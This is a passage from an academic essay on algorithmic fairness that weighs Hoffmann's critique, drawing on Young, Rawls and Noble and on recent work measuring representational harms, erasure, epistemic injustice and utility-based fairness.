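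Errors can also benefit people. Two groups may have the same total error rate even though one mostly benefits from the errors and the other is mostly harmed by them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) calls this pattern "disparate asymmetry" and uses COMPAS as its example, because the tool's errors more often spared white defendants and penalised Black ones. The paper also discusses who gains from leaving such errors alone. A police department that buys software to predict crime will complain if the software misses a crime, but not if it wrongly flags one. The police are not among the groups a fairness metric compares, so an audit of the errors would not show the department's interest in them.

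### Should the worst off come first?

A defender of the usual focus could accept all this and still think researchers should concentrate on disadvantage. Many philosophers believe that helping people matters more the worse off they are. On this view, researchers should spend their limited time on the claimant who cannot pay the rent rather than the one who knows how to appeal. This is a good answer to Hoffmann's charge that attention to disadvantage is patronising, because people who have lost their benefits may not mind being patronised if an audit gets their money back.

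But giving priority to the worst off settles whom to help first, not how to help them. It also requires knowing who they are, and a college could get that wrong by looking at group size or rates of positive predictions. In the benefits example, the agency should first restore payments to the 70 honest people in Group B. The algorithm will keep making mistakes, so to prevent the same result next month, the agency also needs to know why Group A does so well on appeal. If Group A's members have free legal advice, the agency could offer it to Group B too, but if they have friends on the panel, the agency should replace the panel.

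Hoffmann's proposal is compatible with this priority, since she wants researchers to "also account for" how institutions produce advantage while they continue to study disadvantage. She does not give a case in which research on advantage led to a better remedy than research on disadvantage would have. Her argument supports studying both, but it does not establish how researchers should divide their time.

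## Which harms are not losses of rights, opportunities or resources?

Finally, Hoffmann criticizes fairness research for counting only lost rights, opportunities and resources as harms. Hoffmann found that this research covered topics such as hiring, sentencing, school admissions and credit, where an institution gives people something or withholds it. Injuries to dignity and an institution's power to set norms do not fit that pattern.

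Hoffmann's simplest example is a building without wheelchair access. Two people might have the same income and the same legal right to speak at council meetings, but if one of them uses a wheelchair and the meetings are at the top of a flight of stairs, only the other can use that right. Whoever chose the room assumed that everyone could climb stairs. She adds that a ramp or a wheelchair helps only if somebody maintains it, and that other people's attitudes to disability matter too.

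The example is a stronger objection to fairness metrics than to antidiscrimination law. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, leaving certain physical barriers in place is discrimination, so US law can sometimes require a ramp as well as permission to enter. But an auditor who compared how often the council granted speakers' requests would have no data on people who could not reach the room.

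### Young's critique of distribution

Hoffmann's argument draws on Iris Marion Young's criticism of the distributive view of justice, which holds that justice concerns who gets what share of goods. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, Young (1990) finds this view throughout modern political philosophy, including in much socialist writing. She thinks it leads people to treat every question of justice as one of dividing up a stock of goods and comparing portions.

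People who think this way tend to take for granted the institutions that produced the goods and decided who would divide them. Young describes an Ohio city where a major employer announced it was closing its plant, which would put half the city out of work. Residents snickered at talk of compensation. They needed the wages, but they also denied that a private company should have the right to wreck the local economy without consulting anyone, and compensation would have left that right intact.

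Young makes the same point about office workers who spend all day typing numbers into a computer at monitored speeds. Their complaint is about how the firm divides up its work, and it would still be valid if the firm paid them well. Black critics of television objected that programmes mostly showed Black people as criminals, prostitutes or servants. Giving Black people a larger share of some good would not have addressed that complaint, because it was about images.

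Some philosophers try to address such complaints by treating power, opportunity and self-respect as further goods to distribute. Young thinks this makes them look like objects that people own. "Rights are relationships, not things," she writes, in a passage quoted at the start of the book chapter *Rights as property*. A right to free speech, for example, consists of rules about what the police and other people may do when someone speaks, rather than a quantity of something that a person could give away.

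Young thinks distribution matters, and she says that supplying basic goods to people in severe need must come first. But she would start a theory of justice from domination and oppression. In *Five Faces of Citational Injustice*, Popowich (2026) reports that Young defines domination as institutional constraint on people's self-determination, and oppression as institutional constraint on their self-development. The Ohio residents had no say in the closure, so they could complain of domination however much the company paid them. Popowich adds that on the distributive view, justice becomes "simply an optimization problem". A lender also treats justice this way when it adjusts its thresholds until approval rates match.

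### Search results and body scanners

Hoffmann's main example from computing comes from *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), in which Safiya Noble describes the explicit and degrading results that Google gave for the search "black girls". Google had made no decision about any particular girl, so there were no approval or error rates to compare. The results damaged how other people saw Black girls, and perhaps how the girls saw themselves. They could also lead to a loss of rights, opportunities or resources, for instance if they biased an employer, but they would be harmful even without such losses.

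An auditor could measure the share of explicit results in Google searches for "black girls" and for "white girls", but Google could close the gap by making the results for white girls equally degrading. Compensation would not work well either, because it is unclear whom Google should pay, and a payment would not change what people had already seen and believed. Hoffmann writes that apologies, small changes to a system and even money "ring hollow in the face of attacks on one's dignity".

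Hoffmann overstates the contrast with other losses, though. She says that "rights violated can be restored", but no court can give back the two years that someone spent wrongly imprisoned. Courts also award money for libel, an injury to reputation, and such an award is valuable partly because it publicly confirms that someone did wrong. Changes to a system can also be worthwhile. Google later stopped filling the first results for "black girls" with pornography, which was an improvement for anyone who searched afterwards, though it did not undo the impression that earlier results had left.

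The airport scanner that flags Sasha Costanza-Chock, whether the officer presses male or female, is a more mixed case. It marks any part of the body that differs from its template for the chosen sex, and officers then search the passenger there by hand. Transgender travellers lose privacy and perhaps a flight, which are on the usual list of goods. But a stranger has also decided their sex in front of a queue, and a machine has marked their bodies as wrong. Costanza-Chock, whom Hoffmann quotes, worries about the effect of repeating such treatment in "a thousand daily interactions".

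Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 80% of transgender passengers and 10% of everyone else, and engineers reduce the higher figure to 10%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, sparing 70 of every 100 transgender passengers a search. But the officer would still have to choose a sex for each of them. Although each remaining false alarm would count as one false positive, they would not all mean the same thing. An officer might search one passenger because of a forgotten belt buckle and another because of the shape of her body. Paying people after a search would leave the procedure in place for their next flight, whereas a scanner that needed no male or female setting would remove the officer's choice.

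Both cases involve representational harm, which is harm done by how a system depicts, labels or fails to recognise a social group. Researchers have since tried to define and measure it.

### Harm without a gap between groups

Some harms would remain even if an algorithm treated every group alike. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Arvind Narayanan (2025) asks whether it would be just for courts to use the risk assessment tool COMPAS even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it.

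He lists reasons for doubt but does not answer the question. When a court detains people before trial because of their risk scores, it locks them up for what they might do, which arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge a score. Detention also affects the neighbourhoods that many prisoners come from, and better risk scores might delay deeper reforms.

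Suppose that, among both black and white defendants, a tool rates as high-risk 30% of the people who would not be rearrested, and courts detain everyone with that rating. If each group contains 1,000 such people, the courts will detain 300 from each. The false positive rates are equal, but 600 people are in jail to prevent crimes they would not have committed. Comparing the two groups cannot settle whether these detentions are justified. Someone who thinks the state may never detain people for predicted crimes will object to all 600, and someone who thinks it sometimes may will want to know how many crimes the policy prevents.

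Narayanan thinks discrimination became the dominant concern partly because it suited many of the people involved. Computer scientists could turn it into a clean mathematical problem, and legal scholars could apply established law to new puzzles. Journalists found that readers reacted more strongly to a racial gap than to missing procedural protections. This explanation fits Hoffmann's claim that the field adopted the concerns of antidiscrimination law, although Narayanan offers it as a broad impression of the people in the field.

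The COMPAS question supports only part of Hoffmann's case, however, because the harms involved are familiar losses of rights. Detention takes away liberty, and a score that nobody can challenge takes away the chance to defend oneself. The fault is looking only at differences between groups, and a conventional liberal could object to that as strongly as Hoffmann does. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out that in John Rawls's theory of justice, equal basic liberties take priority over fair equality of opportunity. A statistically fair system could therefore still be unjust because it infringed those liberties.

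Narayanan's example from hiring is closer to what Hoffmann has in mind. Some employers make applicants record answers to set questions for software to assess, or play a game about when to pop a virtual balloon. Journalists who tested one video tool, Retorio, found that it scored the same applicant much higher when glasses or a bookshelf were digitally added. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. He argues that such tools would do harm even if they favoured no group, because they demean applicants by making their prospects depend on behaving in ways that a machine scores highly.

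He gives no evidence of how applicants feel about this, and a test by machine need not be demeaning. Few people would call it an insult to test airline pilots in flight simulators, because pilots have to do the same things in the air. The balloon game seems to be demeaning largely because it is pointless and applicants who need work cannot refuse to play. A tool that measured relevant skills would remove some of the insult, though applicants in a one-way interview would still be talking to nobody.

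Narayanan also notes that employers rarely use these tools to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. They use them mostly to fill lower-paid jobs in shops and call centres, while applicants for better-paid jobs get to talk to a person. This harm involves a gap between groups, but the gap lies outside any single system. An audit of a call centre's hiring software cannot show it, because the audit compares applicants to that call centre only with one another.

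### Rawls and self-respect

Liberals have a good reply to the charge that they care only about rights, opportunities and resources. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that a just society must fairly distribute "primary goods", which are things people need whatever they want to do with their lives. His list included rights, opportunities, income and wealth, but also the "social bases of self-respect". By self-respect he meant roughly a person's sense of their own worth and confidence that their plans are worth pursuing. A government can't distribute self-respect itself, but it can provide conditions that support it, such as equal citizenship. On this view, the scanner and the search results can be matters of distributive justice.

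Hoffmann had spent several years developing this reply herself. In her doctoral dissertation, *Google Books as Infrastructure of In/justice*, Hoffmann (2014) criticised what she called the standard way of applying Rawls to information technology, which was to treat information as a good and ask who had access to it. She proposed using his ideas about self-respect and social institutions instead. She then examined three things that a count of how many people could open how many books would not capture: the quality of Google's scans and catalogue data, whether readers could see a book's index in preview mode, and what Google took the value of information to be.

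Hoffmann (2016), in *Privacy, Intellectual Freedom, and Self-Respect*, applied the same idea to libraries and argued that self-respect gave librarians a strong reason to defend their users' privacy. Hoffmann (2017), in *Beyond distributions and primary goods*, reviewed more than 150 articles that had used Rawls's work since 1990 and found that most of the significant ones were about unequal shares of informational goods. She did not consider this a "fatal gap" in the Rawlsian approach, and suggested self-respect as one of two ways forward. Two years later, in *Where fairness fails*, she relied on critics of distributive justice and did not use Rawls in her argument.

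Her other suggestion was to use Rawls's idea of the basic structure, which is how a society's main institutions fit together and assign rights, duties and advantages. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, builds on this idea in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and recommends her 2017 review in a note. He observes that courts, welfare offices and lenders increasingly rely on AI, and concludes that Rawls's principles apply to the systems they use. He argues that people are entitled to know and accept the grounds on which major institutions treat them, so an opaque credit or hiring algorithm would be hard to justify. He also argues that an AI system that affects how society shares out benefits should leave the worst-off people better off than any alternative design would, counting their self-respect as well as their income.

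Gabriel's view of compensation is close to Hoffmann's. He argues that a better design can protect people's self-esteem in ways that later payments cannot, so companies may not build whatever they like just because the government will redistribute wealth afterwards.

Gabriel's theory applies easily to the airport scanner, because passengers there are subject to the state's coercive power, but it is harder to apply to search engines. He thinks search engines probably affect people's lives, including how people see themselves, deeply enough to meet one of his tests. He is less sure that they meet the other, which concerns whether a system helps to keep society's background conditions fair over time. He calls attempts to extend principles of distributive justice to such systems "somewhat inconclusive", but would still require the systems to be compatible with just institutions. It is therefore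 unclear whether the liberal theory that seems best placed to answer Hoffmann fully covers search engines, which are one of her best cases.

The meaning of self-respect is also unclear here. Stark reports in *Rawlsian Self-Respect* that most people who have studied its role in Rawls's theory think he confused two ideals. Gabriel uses "self-respect", "self-esteem" and "self-worth" without distinguishing them. The difference matters for the applicant who has to pop virtual balloons. A confident person might find the game ridiculous and think no less of herself, even though the employer has treated her as someone whose time and dignity do not matter. The employer has wronged her if justice protects people's standing in relation to others, but not if it protects their confidence instead. Some philosophers, such as Elizabeth Anderson, build their theories of equality around standing.

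### Does a longer list answer Young?

Young had already considered adding self-respect to the list, and thought it repeated the mistake of treating relations as things. In the case of transgender travellers, their relationship with the officer and with the people who designed the scanner would have to change, because self-respect is not something an airport can hand out.

Hoffmann makes a similar argument about data, drawing on the legal scholar Julie Cohen. Companies commonly assume that personal data are there for them to collect and profit from. A government could give everyone an equal share of the profits without questioning that assumption. Hoffmann argues that such an assumption affects how people understand the goods already on the list, so it can't be treated as one more good to add.

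A defender of Rawls can answer that his list never included self-respect itself, only its social bases, and that these are largely features of institutions. Equal citizenship, for instance, is a relationship between people. Rawls also didn't take institutions for granted, since the basic structure is the subject of his theory. Young (2006) returned to that idea in *Taking the Basic Structure Seriously*, where she quotes his early statement that he was offering a standard for judging its "distributive aspects". She disagrees largely with that restriction, because she also wants to judge who makes decisions, how a society divides work and whose way of life it treats as normal.

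The defence has a drawback: if equal citizenship and freedom from insult are goods to distribute, almost any complaint about an institution can become a complaint about distribution. The Ohio residents, for example, could restate their original demand as one for a fairer share of decision-making power. The dispute is then mostly about which way of thinking helps people to notice injustice. Young's position is stronger on that question, because people have to notice that something is missing from a list of goods before they can add it.

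A list is more useful for setting priorities than the concept of oppression, which gives an agency with money for one reform no way to compare a humiliating scan with a lost job. Attention to identity can also cause problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* notes that critics fault distributive theories for neglecting disability as part of how people see themselves, but it warns that making identity a component of justice can be "equally problematic". Some wheelchair users may want a council to recognise disability as part of who they are, while others would rather it never came up, but a ramp would help both groups.

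Hoffmann's evidence that a focus on rights, opportunities and wealth is too narrow is weak. She accepts that her criticism would be unconvincing if this focus had clearly improved life for the people most exposed to discrimination. She argues that it has not, and mentions mass incarceration and the growing racial wealth gap in the United States. But prison takes away liberty and a wealth gap is a gap in resources, so both are losses of the kind she says everyone already counts. They may show that the country has never shared those goods fairly, but that would not mean that other kinds of harm have been left out.

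The search results and the scanner are better evidence, and they show that fairness metrics can miss or misdescribe serious harm. They are much weaker evidence against Rawls's theory, which Hoffmann had recommended in 2017 as a way forward.

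## Can stereotyping, erasure and similar harms be measured?

Computer scientists already called some of these harms "representational" when Hoffmann published *Where fairness fails*. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits *The Problem with Bias*, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented in 2017, with dividing the harms of machine learning into representational harm and allocative harm. A system does allocative harm when it withholds a resource or an opportunity. Crawford explained the distinction in a keynote at a large machine learning conference, also in 2017. Gizmodo (2017) reported her point that "bias" usually has a narrower meaning in the field, such as an error in estimation or an unrepresentative sample.

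One system can both demean people and steer them away from opportunities. Suppose a careers chatbot tells a girl that women are terrible at maths and leaves engineering out of its suggestions. An auditor could count how often it suggests engineering to girls and to boys, but couldn't tell from its records how much the remark demeaned anyone. To measure that, the auditor would need a countable proxy.

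### Measuring what nobody can observe

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot see. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) recommend that computer scientists adopt the social scientists' method, measurement modelling. It starts from a construct, an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers then operationalise the construct by linking it to things they can observe. The simplest choice for socioeconomic status is income, but this assumes that income reflects status well. Income would understate the status of an artist with a large inheritance and few sales.

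Even measurements of observable things contain errors. A reported height, for example, is the true height plus an error, and random errors cancel out when many reports are averaged. But Jacobs and Wallach cite research finding that men on dating websites exaggerated their height more often and by more than women did, so averaging the reports would overstate men's height more than women's.

A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results. A system that scored teachers by their pupils' test results gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. The table applies them to an invented measure that rates how demeaning a chatbot is by counting insulting words.

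| Aspect of validity | Question | Applied to the count of insults |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A notoriously abusive chatbot should score high |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The count misses patronising praise |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures that researchers have already validated? | Scores should roughly match careful ratings by people |
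| Discriminant | Does it pick up something unrelated? | The count may rise with harmless slang |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not part of the measure? | High-scoring chatbots should draw more complaints |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | Training on abusive forums should raise the score |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Developers may stop the chatbot from mentioning some groups at all |

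Agreement between two measures doesn't prove that either is valid. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably match those of another tool that also used arrests as a proxy for crime, since both would have the same flaw.

They also treat fairness as a construct whose meaning people will always dispute. On their account, ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about values, and the mathematics hid this from the people most affected by the scores. They add that metrics comparing groups leave out much of what philosophers and lawyers mean by fairness.

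### Three ways to count a stereotype

Generative AI makes validity harder to achieve, because a chatbot's answers are open-ended and two readers may judge the same answer differently. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, compare three widely used ways to measure stereotyping in generated text:

- The first asks a model to describe, say, a Black woman and a white woman, and counts the words that set the marginalised group's description apart.
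- The second changes one word in a prompt, such as "baker" to "accountant", and collects many answers to each version. Another model rates how positive they are, and the researcher compares the two sets of ratings.
- The third looks up a text's words in a list that psychologists have scored for emotions such as joy and disgust, and averages the scores.

All three measures are supposed to capture stereotyping, but they produce a word count, a distance between sets of ratings and an average emotion, and nobody can convert one into another. A superficially kind but dehumanising description could pass the second test. The third ignores context, so it may give a worse score to a story that is appropriately sad. None has a threshold above which a result counts as unacceptable.

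Truong and colleagues want researchers to specify three things before they choose a metric. These are the harm or benefit, the "morally arbitrary" factors that should make no difference to it, and the "morally decisive" factors that may. If b is the harm or benefit, s and s′ are any two values of the arbitrary factors, and d is a level of the decisive ones, fairness requires

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

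where F is the distribution of the harm or benefit. For example, a coding assistant might justifiably work better for people who can program, but among people with equal skill it should work equally well for women and men.

This makes the assumptions behind a metric easier to see. But the formula still requires only equality, so a chatbot that insulted every group equally often would satisfy it. Truong and colleagues partly address this by also asking for thresholds. They suggest that a 1% rate of offensive answers might be acceptable in a general assistant but high enough to keep a mental health chatbot off the market.

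### What a text does and what happens to people

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, think much of the confusion comes from the word "harm", which researchers sometimes use for what a system produces and sometimes for what then happens to people. The group works at Microsoft Research and includes Alexandra Chouldechova, whose equation showed why error rates and predictive parity conflict, and Hanna Wallach.

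Corvi and colleagues separate the two meanings with a theory from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which an utterance such as "Can you pass the salt?" has three dimensions: the words themselves, what the speaker does with them (here, making a request), and their effects in the world, which may or may not include someone passing the salt. A language model has no intentions, so they base the purpose of its text on what a human reader would take it to be.

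They say that a text does representational harm when its effects include entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, which is an arrangement that gives some people more power, status or opportunity than others. Three kinds of text do this:

- A stereotyping text describes members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and implies that the characteristic is a mark of truly belonging to the group. The characteristic can be flattering.
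- A demeaning text lowers a group's standing by marking its members as different, without implying that the characteristic is what makes someone a real member. Comparing the members of a group to babies is one example.
- An erasing text leaves out differences that matter, for instance by denying that a group exists or claiming that two groups are basically the same.

The careers chatbot's remark, "Women are terrible at math", is an example that Corvi and colleagues take from earlier research on FairPrism, a collection of 5,000 AI-generated texts that people had checked for stereotyping and demeaning language. Their analysis goes as follows:

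1. The words are the sentence itself.
2. The act is a claim about the world. It presents women as alike and as different from men, and implies that a woman who is good at maths is not a typical woman.
3. The immediate result is that the text has stereotyped women.
4. The first effect in the world is to entrench a hierarchy between men and women. Corvi and colleagues hold that this happens as soon as the system produces the text.
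5. Later effects depend on readers. A teacher may come to believe the claim, or a girl may feel hurt by it.

If the chatbot also steers girls away from engineering, Corvi and colleagues would say that it enacts the hierarchy as well as entrenching it. They define allocative harm as enacting such a hierarchy.

The sentence "Sally is terrible at math" does not link Sally's ability to any group. It may be true, and Sally may not even be human. FairPrism nevertheless treated such remarks as milder stereotypes and asked people to judge how strong each one was. Corvi and colleagues predict that annotators would disagree less if they identified particular types of act instead.

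The approach can miss patterns across reports. Suppose the chatbot writes reports on 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys with the same marks, and calls 300 of the girls and 100 of the boys terrible at maths. No single report would count as stereotyping, but together they would show an obvious bias. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they look for particular acts rather than differences in distribution. An auditor would need a traditional comparison between groups to find this bias.

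The fourth step is the weakest. An annotator can read the text and identify the act, but can only assume its effect on the hierarchy. A sentence that nobody believes and one that discourages a thousand schoolgirls get the same label. This fits badly with a theory in which the meaning of a text depends on how people interpret it. A count of stereotyping sentences therefore measures the chatbot's behaviour and is at best a sign of possible injury.

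Corvi and colleagues accept part of this point. They say nobody can tell from a system's output alone whether it has made people less able to take part in public debate, and that researchers would probably have to study people's behaviour over time. They also describe a proposal by Jennifer Chien and David Danks to define representational harm by its psychological effects, such as stress and changes in how people see themselves. This definition is closer to the injury, but feelings are also an imperfect guide, because the confident applicant who laughs at the balloon game would report no distress.

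### Finding what is missing

Erasure is particularly hard to measure because the evidence is often an absence. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, found that earlier definitions were either too broad to apply, such as a lack of "adequate representation", or too closely tied to one task, such as labelling images. To look for the erasure of countries, one study they discuss compared each country's share of the world's English speakers with how likely a model was to complete "I am from" with that country's name. Liu and colleagues ask why those two figures should match, and whether a mismatch would show the erasure of a country or of its English speakers.

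They propose that anyone who claims to have found erasure should specify six things. Their example is a program that summarises a news story with the words "He then died in an officer-involved shooting."

| Component | In the example |
|---|---|
| Target: what the text erases | The part police officers played in the death |
| Object of analysis: where to look | The summary |
| Background conditions: the pattern it would be wrong to repeat | News media playing down police violence |
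| Base knowledge: what the text should reflect | The original article |
| Alternative: a better version | "police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis: how the text hides the target | Wording that leaves out who fired |

The base knowledge prevents unreasonable accusations, because the program could hardly be blamed for leaving out who fired if the article did not say. Every summary omits something, so the background conditions explain why this omission matters.

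Liu and colleagues then used the six components to examine nine papers on erasure in language technology. The papers rarely described a better alternative, and some were vague about which historical pattern they referred to. One measured how much less a model wrote about culture when describing countries in the Global South, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised parts of the world. Liu and colleagues had to infer that the paper's goal was equal coverage of culture for every country.

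The definition does not settle whether a summary is unjust. People who disagree about the police will probably disagree about the background conditions too, but they will know where they disagree. Liu and colleagues apply the definition only to what a system produces, but say researchers could also use it to study how developers design a system or how the system affects its users. They cite Hoffmann's warning, from *Terms of Inclusion*, that "tweaks to data input fields" will not overcome hierarchies of power.

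### Asking people who know the place

Someone also has to notice that a picture or sentence is wrong. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, worked with four universities outside the national capitals of Ghana, Nigeria and India. They asked students to red-team programs that turn written prompts into images, which means deliberately trying to make the programs fail. Lecturers supervised the students, and workshops introduced them to AI safety and encouraged them to draw on local metaphors and symbols.

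| Place | Participants identified | Harmful prompt-image pairs submitted | A failure that participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Coast, Ghana | 81 | 6,565 | For a surgeon from the Ewe people, a model showed a white man operating on a sheep |
| Kano, Nigeria | 183 | 5,152 | A model produced a cat's eye, which some people there associate with witchcraft |
| Mangalore, Karnataka, India | 140 | 7,536 | A performer of Yakshagana, a local art form, wore a generic classical dancer's costume |
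| Phagwara, Punjab, India | 120 | 6,886 | The goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of a veena |

The true number of participants in Karnataka may be higher, because many records had lost the identity of the person who submitted them.

The researchers sorted the students' written comments into the three categories from Corvi and colleagues, leaving out Nigeria, where few students had written any. Erasure was the most common problem. They also found stereotypes, such as Indian weddings that were always North Indian, and demeaning images, such as ordinary streets and homes that looked poor and dirty. Some complaints fitted none of the three categories. For example, students objected to images of people breaking religious rules, to omens such as a broken mirror, and to an Indian child greeting an elder with a handshake instead of touching the elder's feet.

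An earlier online exercise had used the same interface, and an estimated 57% of its participants came from North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections. Something specific to a culture was mentioned in 74% of the earlier prompts, compared with 58% of the students' prompts. But many of the earlier mentions were about art, while the students' prompts covered a wider range of subjects, including food, ritual and social life.

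The numbers do not measure how often the programs cause harm, because the universities recruited people to look for failures. All the participants were students, and the training materials were in English. Local knowledge also does not settle which complaints should count. One participant in India submitted a prompt for a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque. A developer who blocked such images might spare some people offence but make a religious minority less visible. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond in these cases.

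The study's 26,139 submissions are evidence about images, but it also contains slight evidence about injury to people. In Punjab the researchers paid for access to a mental health counsellor, and about 39% of the students used it. The figure can't isolate the effect of stereotypes, because students may have seen the counsellor for other reasons and some of the prompts were about violence or sex.

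### Sharing out credibility

A system can also harm people by affecting who gets believed. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two kinds of epistemic injustice, meaning wrongs to people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice makes listeners give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot make sense of their own experience because society lacks the concepts for it.

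Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, turn these wrongs into gaps. If I\* is what a person ought to have, such as credibility that matches her reliability, and I is what she actually has, her deficit is

Δ = |I\* − I|

They then borrow indices that economists use for unequal incomes and apply them to goods such as credibility, attention and the chance of being heard. One is the Hoover index. For N people, where person i has an amount νᵢ and the average amount is ν̄, the index is

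H = Σ|νᵢ − ν̄| / (2Nν̄)

It gives the share of the total that would have to move from people above the average to people below it for everyone to have the same amount.

Suppose a landlord's software scores tenants' repair reports for credibility, and staff read the highest-scoring reports first. Five tenants are equally reliable and all deserve a 9, but the software gives them 9, 9, 6, 3 and 3. The average is 6 and the distances from it add up to 12, so H = 12 / (2 × 5 × 6) = 0.2. This means a fifth of the total credibility would have to move from the higher-scored tenants to the lower-scored ones to make the scores equal. The table compares these scores with three ways of making them equal.

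| Scores | Hoover index | Average deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 6, 3, 3 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 0 |

The index gives a perfect score in all three equal cases, including the one in which the software treats every tenant as a probable liar, so anyone who uses it needs to report the deficits too. Calculating the deficits requires knowing how reliable each tenant really is, and the landlord and the tenants often disagree about that.

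The index also does not show whether the two tenants with the lowest scores belong to the same ethnic group. Quaresmini and colleagues use a separate index to measure how far apart groups are. In their simulation of 100 users in two groups, a platform repeatedly increased some users' influence. Attention became more unequal overall when the platform chose those users at random than when it favoured one group, but favouring one group separated the groups more. An auditor who measured only overall inequality would have preferred the platform that favoured one group.

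Quaresmini and colleagues treat credibility as something to share out so that they can measure it. They call this a simplification and say that it "does not fully capture the normative structure of epistemic wrongs". If the software lowers a tenant's credibility score because of her accent, the landlord has wronged her even if a technician later corrects the score.

### Another quantity to equalise?

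The simplification is close to the mistake that Iris Marion Young accused philosophers of making when they treated relations between people as goods to distribute. A sceptic could say the same of the whole field, because Hoffmann objected to a narrow set of measurements and researchers responded with more measurements. Companies also have an interest in the results, since a falling count of stereotypes is good publicity, which fits Hoffmann's later writing on companies' talk of inclusion.

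The objection is strong against the credibility indices and any other rule that a system can satisfy by insulting everyone equally, but it is weaker against the definitions of stereotyping and erasure. An annotator who followed Corvi and colleagues could have called Google's results for "black girls" demeaning without looking at the results for any other group, so Google could not have passed the test by making other groups' results worse. These definitions also depend on which group has had less power, whereas demographic parity stays the same if the two groups change places. Corvi and colleagues require a harmful hierarchy, and Liu and colleagues require a pattern of past injustice. On this point, the people who build the measures have done much of what Hoffmann asked for.

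Even a good definition of a harm can have bad effects once a company sets a target based on it. The easiest way for a developer to reduce demeaning remarks about a group may be to stop the system from discussing the group. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which lists of banned words, meant to prevent harmful speech, could also prevent people from talking about race. Measuring erasure alongside demeaning remarks would help to catch this problem. Jacobs and Wallach would count this side effect as a failure of consequential validity, and they warn that people may uncritically adopt a system labelled fair. Measurement theory therefore already covers Hoffmann's worry about how companies will use the numbers, although a company with favourable results has little reason to check for harmful side effects.

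Measurement is least useful against the power to set norms. A count of wrongly flagged transgender passengers could help campaigners remove the scanner's male and female settings, but it could just as easily lead the manufacturer to improve both templates instead. Similarly, the study gave the students in Kano and Cape Coast a say in what counted as a bad image, but not in whether a company should release the program that made it.

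## Can mathematical models of fairness be widened to meet the critique?

Some researchers have responded to criticism of fairness metrics by counting more kinds of harm. Others have tried to change the mathematics of fairness to cover the consequences of a decision, the inequality that existed before it, or the neighbourhoods people come from.

### What is a decision worth to the people it affects?

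Approving a loan can help one borrower and ruin another, but demographic parity counts both approvals as equally good. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, propose comparing groups by utility instead, meaning the benefit or harm that decisions do to the people they affect. Anyone who uses their framework has to make four choices:

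- how good or bad each possible result is for the person concerned
- which groups to compare
- which people within those groups have equally strong claims, since a borrower who would repay may have a better claim to a loan than one who would not
- how benefits should be spread between the groups, which the researchers call the pattern of justice

The first choice requires a weight for each combination of decision and outcome. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives example weights for loans. The table applies them to the hypothetical bank whose system satisfied equalized odds.

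| | Weight | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | +10 | 400 | 160 |
| Approved, would not repay | −5 | 100 | 160 |
| Refused, would repay | −1 | 100 | 40 |
| Refused, would not repay | 0 | 400 | 640 |
| Average utility of all applicants | | 3.40 | 0.76 |

Group 1 gets more than four times as much from the bank's decisions as Group 2. But if only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, the bank should compare only those people, and their average utility is 7.8 in both groups. The size of the gap therefore depends on whose claims count.

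With U for utility, A for the group, J for whatever determines the strength of a person's claim, and E for an average, strict equality requires

E(U | J = j, A = a) = E(U | J = j, A = b)

Baumann and colleagues prove that the standard metrics are special cases of this formula. Demographic parity follows if every approval is worth the same, every refusal is worth the same, and everyone has an equal claim. Equal opportunity follows if only the people who merit the favourable decision have a claim. A lender that adopts equal opportunity therefore assumes that a loan is worth the same to every good borrower, and that what happens to people who default does not matter for fairness. It also assumes that justice means equality, the assumption Baumann and colleagues most want people to reconsider.

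### Levelling down

Suppose a lender can choose between two rules. The first gives two groups an average utility of 50 each, and the second gives them 60 and 80. The table shows which rule is better under each pattern of justice.

| Pattern | What it requires | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | Equal utility for the groups | (50, 50) |
| Maximin | The highest possible utility for the worst-off group | (60, 80) |
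| Prioritarianism | The highest total, with extra weight for the worst-off group | (60, 80) |
| Sufficientarianism | A minimum utility for every group | Either, if the minimum is 50; only (60, 80), if it is 55 |

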